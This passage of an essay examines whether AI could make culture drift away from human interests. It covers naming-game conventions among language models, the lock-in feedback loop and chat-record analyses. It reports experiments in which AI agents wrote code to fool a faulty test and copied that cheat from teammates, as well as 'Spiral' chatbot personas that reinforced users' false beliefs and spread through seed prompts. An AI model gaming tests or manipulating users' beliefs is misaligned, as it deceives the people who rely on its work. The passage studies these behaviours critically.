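2. This limits how harmful culture can become, because a custom that destroys its carriers disappears with them.
3. AI systems increasingly produce culture, pass it on and respond to it.
4. Cultural variants could therefore spread without benefiting people, and eventually without passing through people at all.

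People would end up worse off only if these variants were also harmful on balance and nothing else eliminated them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### The limit on harmful customs

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today. Kulveit compares it to a virus so deadly that it kills its hosts before they can infect enough other people.

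The following example of this limit uses invented numbers. Suppose each follower of a custom wins over one person every two years for ten years. That makes five new followers each, so the custom spreads. Followers of a more extreme version win over people at a rate of two a year, but the custom kills them after three months. Each wins over only half a person on average, so the custom dies out. But if their writings stay online, and chatbots that repeat them win over another 0.6 people per dead follower, the total rises to 1.1 and the custom spreads even though it kills everyone who adopts it.

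One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million. They gave up the belief, presumably because they saw the prophecy fail. The limit therefore depends partly on people noticing what a custom does to them, and they could still notice this after the change that Kulveit describes.

The limit has also never been strict. Boyd and Richerson argued that culture can spread variants that leave people with fewer descendants, because people learn from others besides their parents. A teacher with no time for children of her own may pass on her way of life to hundreds of pupils. Having few children doesn't harm people who choose to, but harmful habits such as smoking can spread from person to person in the same way. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries without endangering the families that practised it. So the first two steps of the argument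 support only the claim that culture could not become fatal to most of its carriers, not the claim that it used to serve people well.

### Do variants still have to pass through people?

In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. After a journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, AI systems soon cited the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a case that needed even less human help, in which language models presented a fake eye disease to users as real after researchers invented it in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it.

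People wrote the original text in both cases, and people could still laugh at the glue. But the cases support the third step, since machines kept variants in circulation that readers would probably have ignored.

The fourth step is harder to defend. The reader who pointed out how many Xhosa there are today also objected that, by the same logic, world culture should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa minds to spread. Another commenter answered that such ideas would have no tendency to help or harm the Xhosa.

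Cultural variants that spread among machines can be dangerous to people even if their spread doesn't depend on how they affect people. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to chatbots, notes that many of the worst human epidemics came from animals. A germ that lives mainly in another species loses little when it kills a person. However, most animal germs never harm people. Variants that spread among machines might also be mostly harmless, so the risk depends on how many are harmful and what stops the harmful ones.

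People can still stop many cultural changes that don't serve their interests by choosing which AI products to pay for and by voting for governments that regulate them. When OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it within days, so companies evidently still respond to customers. But some protesters had come to see the model as a friend or lover, so using it had shaped their wish to keep it.

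Commenters on Kulveit's essay disagree about how much property and elections would protect people. One, who lives in Belgium, argued that someone whose work becomes worthless would still have savings, police protection and a vote, and that a government that let people starve would lose the next election. The commenter thought that losing those protections would take a coup, which is a familiar worry and would not be gradual. Kulveit replied that wealth and votes don't help people whose preferences have changed. They might decide, for example, that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and willingly hand over their resources. The commenter accepted that many people may use their resources badly but saw this as a matter of degree, since people already do.

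That exchange leaves open how to tell a harmful change in preferences from an ordinary change of mind. Many people today hold views that would have appalled their great-grandparents, and consider this progress. One possible test is whether people would still endorse the change after learning how it came about, but this too relies on judgements that the culture has shaped.

### Competition between institutions

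Companies, churches and states also carry norms, and competition between them can remove harmful norms. A firm that cheats its customers tends to lose them. This check works only while the firm's success depends on people.

Suppose a firm has a human check every decision that affects a customer. The check raises its costs by 10 percent of its income, but human customers value it enough to spend 15 percent more. If all the customers are human, the firm gains 5 percent, and rivals copy it. If half the spending comes from software agents that compare only price and specifications, the check brings in 7.5 percent and still costs 10. Firms that drop it then grow faster, and the practice declines without anyone having decided against it. It spreads only when people control more than two-thirds of the spending.

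A government could require every firm to do the check, which would remove the disadvantage at home but not against foreign rivals. Competition could therefore protect human interests or erode them, depending on who the buyers are. A software agent that closely follows its owner's wishes would count as a human customer in this example. Whether culture and markets continue to serve people thus depends partly on how well AI agents represent the people they act for.

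### Conventions among language models

If machines are to carry culture by themselves, they need to form norms without people setting them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models can do this with a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five encounters, but its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

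With each of the four models tested, groups settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the models, and groups as large as 200 also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models.

Part of this was individual bias, since agents offered the whole alphabet overwhelmingly began with A. But a group could also favour a letter that its members did not. In a game with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference on their first turn, choosing M 50.8 percent of the time, but by the third turn they chose it 56.3 percent of the time. The share rose because of how agents reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing agents one at a time, before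 they had any history, would not have revealed this group bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25 percent.

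Human groups may also develop collective bias of this kind, although the researchers suggest it may be specific to language models. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things, and weak individual biases drew separate groups towards the same categories. The naming game was also limited to single letters, with no right answer and no consequences for anyone outside the game, and each group consisted of copies of one model. It shows that a norm can arise among AI agents without anyone intending it, but not that such norms tend to be bad for people.

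### Cheating that spreads

Later experiments used a norm that does matter to people. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code designed to fool the test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

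Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34 percent) still cheated.

The largest experiment tracked this behaviour in 12 networks of 256 agents over five rounds. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

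In cultural terms, this is transmission through social learning. It is less clear what the agents learned. They may have treated the cheat as a sign of what the group allowed, and agents did copy an identical cheat more often when it was labeled "accepted". But the cheat was also the only working example of how to pass the test, so some agents may have learned only a technique.

The behaviour also did not last long. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, slightly above 32. Human customs last because people remember them, but these agents would need a shared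 archive, or later training on their own accepted work, to keep a custom for long.

Models also differed in susceptibility. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

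Neither Vaid nor Ashery and colleagues included people in their groups. Their results are therefore weak evidence about human culture, which would change only if people adopted the agents' norms or lived with the consequences. Code that passes its tests without working properly could have such consequences, since someone may rely on it. The experiments support the claim that machines can pass norms to one another, but they did not test whether human interests would stop constraining those norms. People could still have fixed the faulty test.

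### Personas that users copied to one another

Chatbot personas that spread with their users' help come closer to Kulveit's fear. The main account, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), describes cases she collected by hand, mostly from Reddit. In a typical case, a user announced in spring 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened", and the two then posted manifestos together about consciousness, recursion and a mystical "Spiral".

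Users passed on the personas in two main ways. "Seeds" were prompts that produced a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even with a newer model. "Spores" were files that recorded a particular persona so a user could restart it in a new chat or on another company's model. Some users also posted texts hoping that future models would learn from them.

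Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Lopez assumes that 190 million people use ChatGPT each day, which would mean about one case for every 19,000 users. The true number could be higher, because private conversations leave no public trace, or lower, because one person can run several accounts. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30 percent of cases progressed to a larger project, such as spreading seeds. But Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, cites a report by The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no response.

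These case reports can't show how often such conversations do harm, because Lopez was looking for the pattern, had few full transcripts and had no comparison group. She thinks most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, though some seemed benign and one may have prevented a suicide.

It is also unclear how much the personas spread from person to person. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that the same model had given many people the same ideas separately. Lopez traced most cases to GPT-4o and saw the phenomenon subside in August 2025, when OpenAI retired the model. As with "delve", one company's decision may have mattered more than anything users did. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots were probably just copying cult-like language from their training data.

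Some evidence suggests that the themes help such ideas to spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) evolved ideas to pass between language-model agents and reports recurring talk of resonance, echoes, mirrors and the survival of consciousness. This resembles an attractor. But the paper identified the themes by hand, and models trained after the spring of 2025 may have had the Spiral posts in their training data.

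A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that users who believed they had met a suffering, conscious being had an ordinary reason to help it, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Another replied that the claims that spread best will spread whether or not they are true. These points can both be true, but the first is needed to predict which personas will spread, because a persona's success depends on what people find convincing. In Lopez's cases, the variants still passed through human minds and depended on human sympathy.

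*Persona Parasitology* uses the comparison with parasites to predict how much harm a persona will do, depending on how it spreads. A persona that depends on a long private relationship should do limited harm, because it needs the user to keep coming back. One that spreads by getting people to post online can do more harm, and one that spreads through training data can do the most, since the user need only upload the text once. Distinct strains should therefore have appeared by late 2026, and personas that still looked alike would be evidence against strong selection. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still described communities converging on the same images, above all the spiral. This counts somewhat against the prediction, though *Philosophical vertigo* draws on accounts from 2025.

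### The lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs might also harden through ordinary use of AI, without any cult-like persona. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper defines *lock-in* as one set of beliefs becoming and staying dominant while the alternatives fade.

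The feedback loop between users and models strengthens beliefs because people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user suspects that a certain herb cures colds. She later reads the same claim in the output of a model trained on her conversations, among others. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, and the next model is trained on her more confident statements.

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation each round. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group locks in on a wrong value if

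(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product of the group size and the two weights is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21 percent each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. New observations add only a fixed amount each round, so the earliest ones dominate. About 61 percent of the group's final belief comes from the first ten rounds, no matter how many follow. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the recirculated confidence shrinks with each trip and the group finds the truth.

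The result is less alarming than it sounds, because "wrong" here means anything other than exactly right. In this example, the final belief still averages the early observations of 100 people, so it would typically miss the truth by less than 3 percent of the usual error in one observation. Lock-in does real damage when early errors all point the same way, as with a shared prejudice, but the model excludes that case.

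The condition also seems easy to meet only because the weights stay the same as the group grows. If an AI that learns from 100 people gives each a hundredth of the weight, the left side shrinks to λ₂, and lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when the group is larger.

They also simulated 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. In each of 200 rounds, the agents consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, the agents' varied opinions converged on nearly a single view, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American judge, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

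Because the same model played every agent, the agents may have been drifting towards its typical answer, as texts do when they are retold many times. They also received no outside evidence that could have corrected them. A run with several models, or with an authority that repeated the view of a randomly chosen agent, would help to separate the effect of the loop from the model's tendencies.

### What the chat records show

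Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts from people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random tended to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

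Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model, because each version was trained on newer human data. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches for which they had data. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures fell after switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them.

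The records show what people wrote about, not how firmly they believed it. Someone may ask fewer moral questions because a new version refuses some of them, or because she has finished an ethics course. Switching versions changes the model's abilities as well as its training data, so a drop at that point can't be attributed to the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users.

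Lock-in is a plausible mechanism, but there is no good evidence yet that it is happening in real populations. Qiu and colleagues' model also leaves out forces that work against the loop, such as fact-checking and AI systems that learn from sources other than people.

### Proposed responses and their costs

Keeping several AI models in use is a common proposal, but under the lock-in formula it helps only if the models learn from different people. With 1,000 people and both weights at 0.05, the formula gives 2.5 for a single AI, well above the threshold. If ten AIs each serve 100 people and learn only from them, the value for each is 0.25, and nobody locks in. But if all 1,000 people use all ten AIs and split their trust evenly, and each AI learns from everybody, the result is 2.5 again. Keeping the models separate gives each one less data, which probably makes its answers worse.

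Giving each person their own model does not solve the problem either, since Qiu and colleagues note that this merely shrinks the echo chamber to one user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models such a user, who reasons perfectly but talks to a chatbot that flatters her. She can grow more confident in false beliefs even if the chatbot says only true things, or if she knows that it may be flattering her, though knowing this lowers the risk.

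Boundaries between groups might limit the spread of harmful norms, and Zhong and colleagues found that they can also protect more varied ways of using AI. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26 percent of agents where neighbours mostly knew one another and 34 percent where links were random, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference. Boundaries also slow the spread of good ideas, so a village that shuts out a dangerous health fad may also miss a new vaccine.

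When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent. In a team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were less effective after a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82 percent still cheated. Ashery and colleagues and Vaid both recommend testing AI agents in groups, which costs more than testing them individually because there are so many possible groups.

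Lopez recommends that companies remove Spiral texts from training data. This would remove one way the texts can influence new models, but someone has to decide what else counts as contamination. Lopez would also leave out all discussion of consciousness, partly to make a model's self-reports easier for researchers to judge. Training that way would leave a model with little information about a subject that people have argued over for thousands of years. *Persona Parasitology* warns that filters may favour subtler personas, and that heavy-handed measures could remove all personality from chatbots.

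The public could also choose the values that AI models follow, through elections, citizens' assemblies or surveys. This would take the decision away from a few companies, but a single public choice can make models just as uniform. If 60 percent of people want blunt advice and 40 percent want tactful advice, a majority vote gives everyone blunt advice. Separate votes in each country would keep more variety between countries, but minorities within each country would still get a model they don't want.

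Kulveit's more basic objection to relying on votes is that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. Public choice protects people only if their preferences are still partly their own. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that current training methods treat human feedback as if models could not influence it. Developers could give more weight to feedback from people who have not discussed a question with a chatbot, but such people are becoming rarer and may differ from everyone else in other ways.
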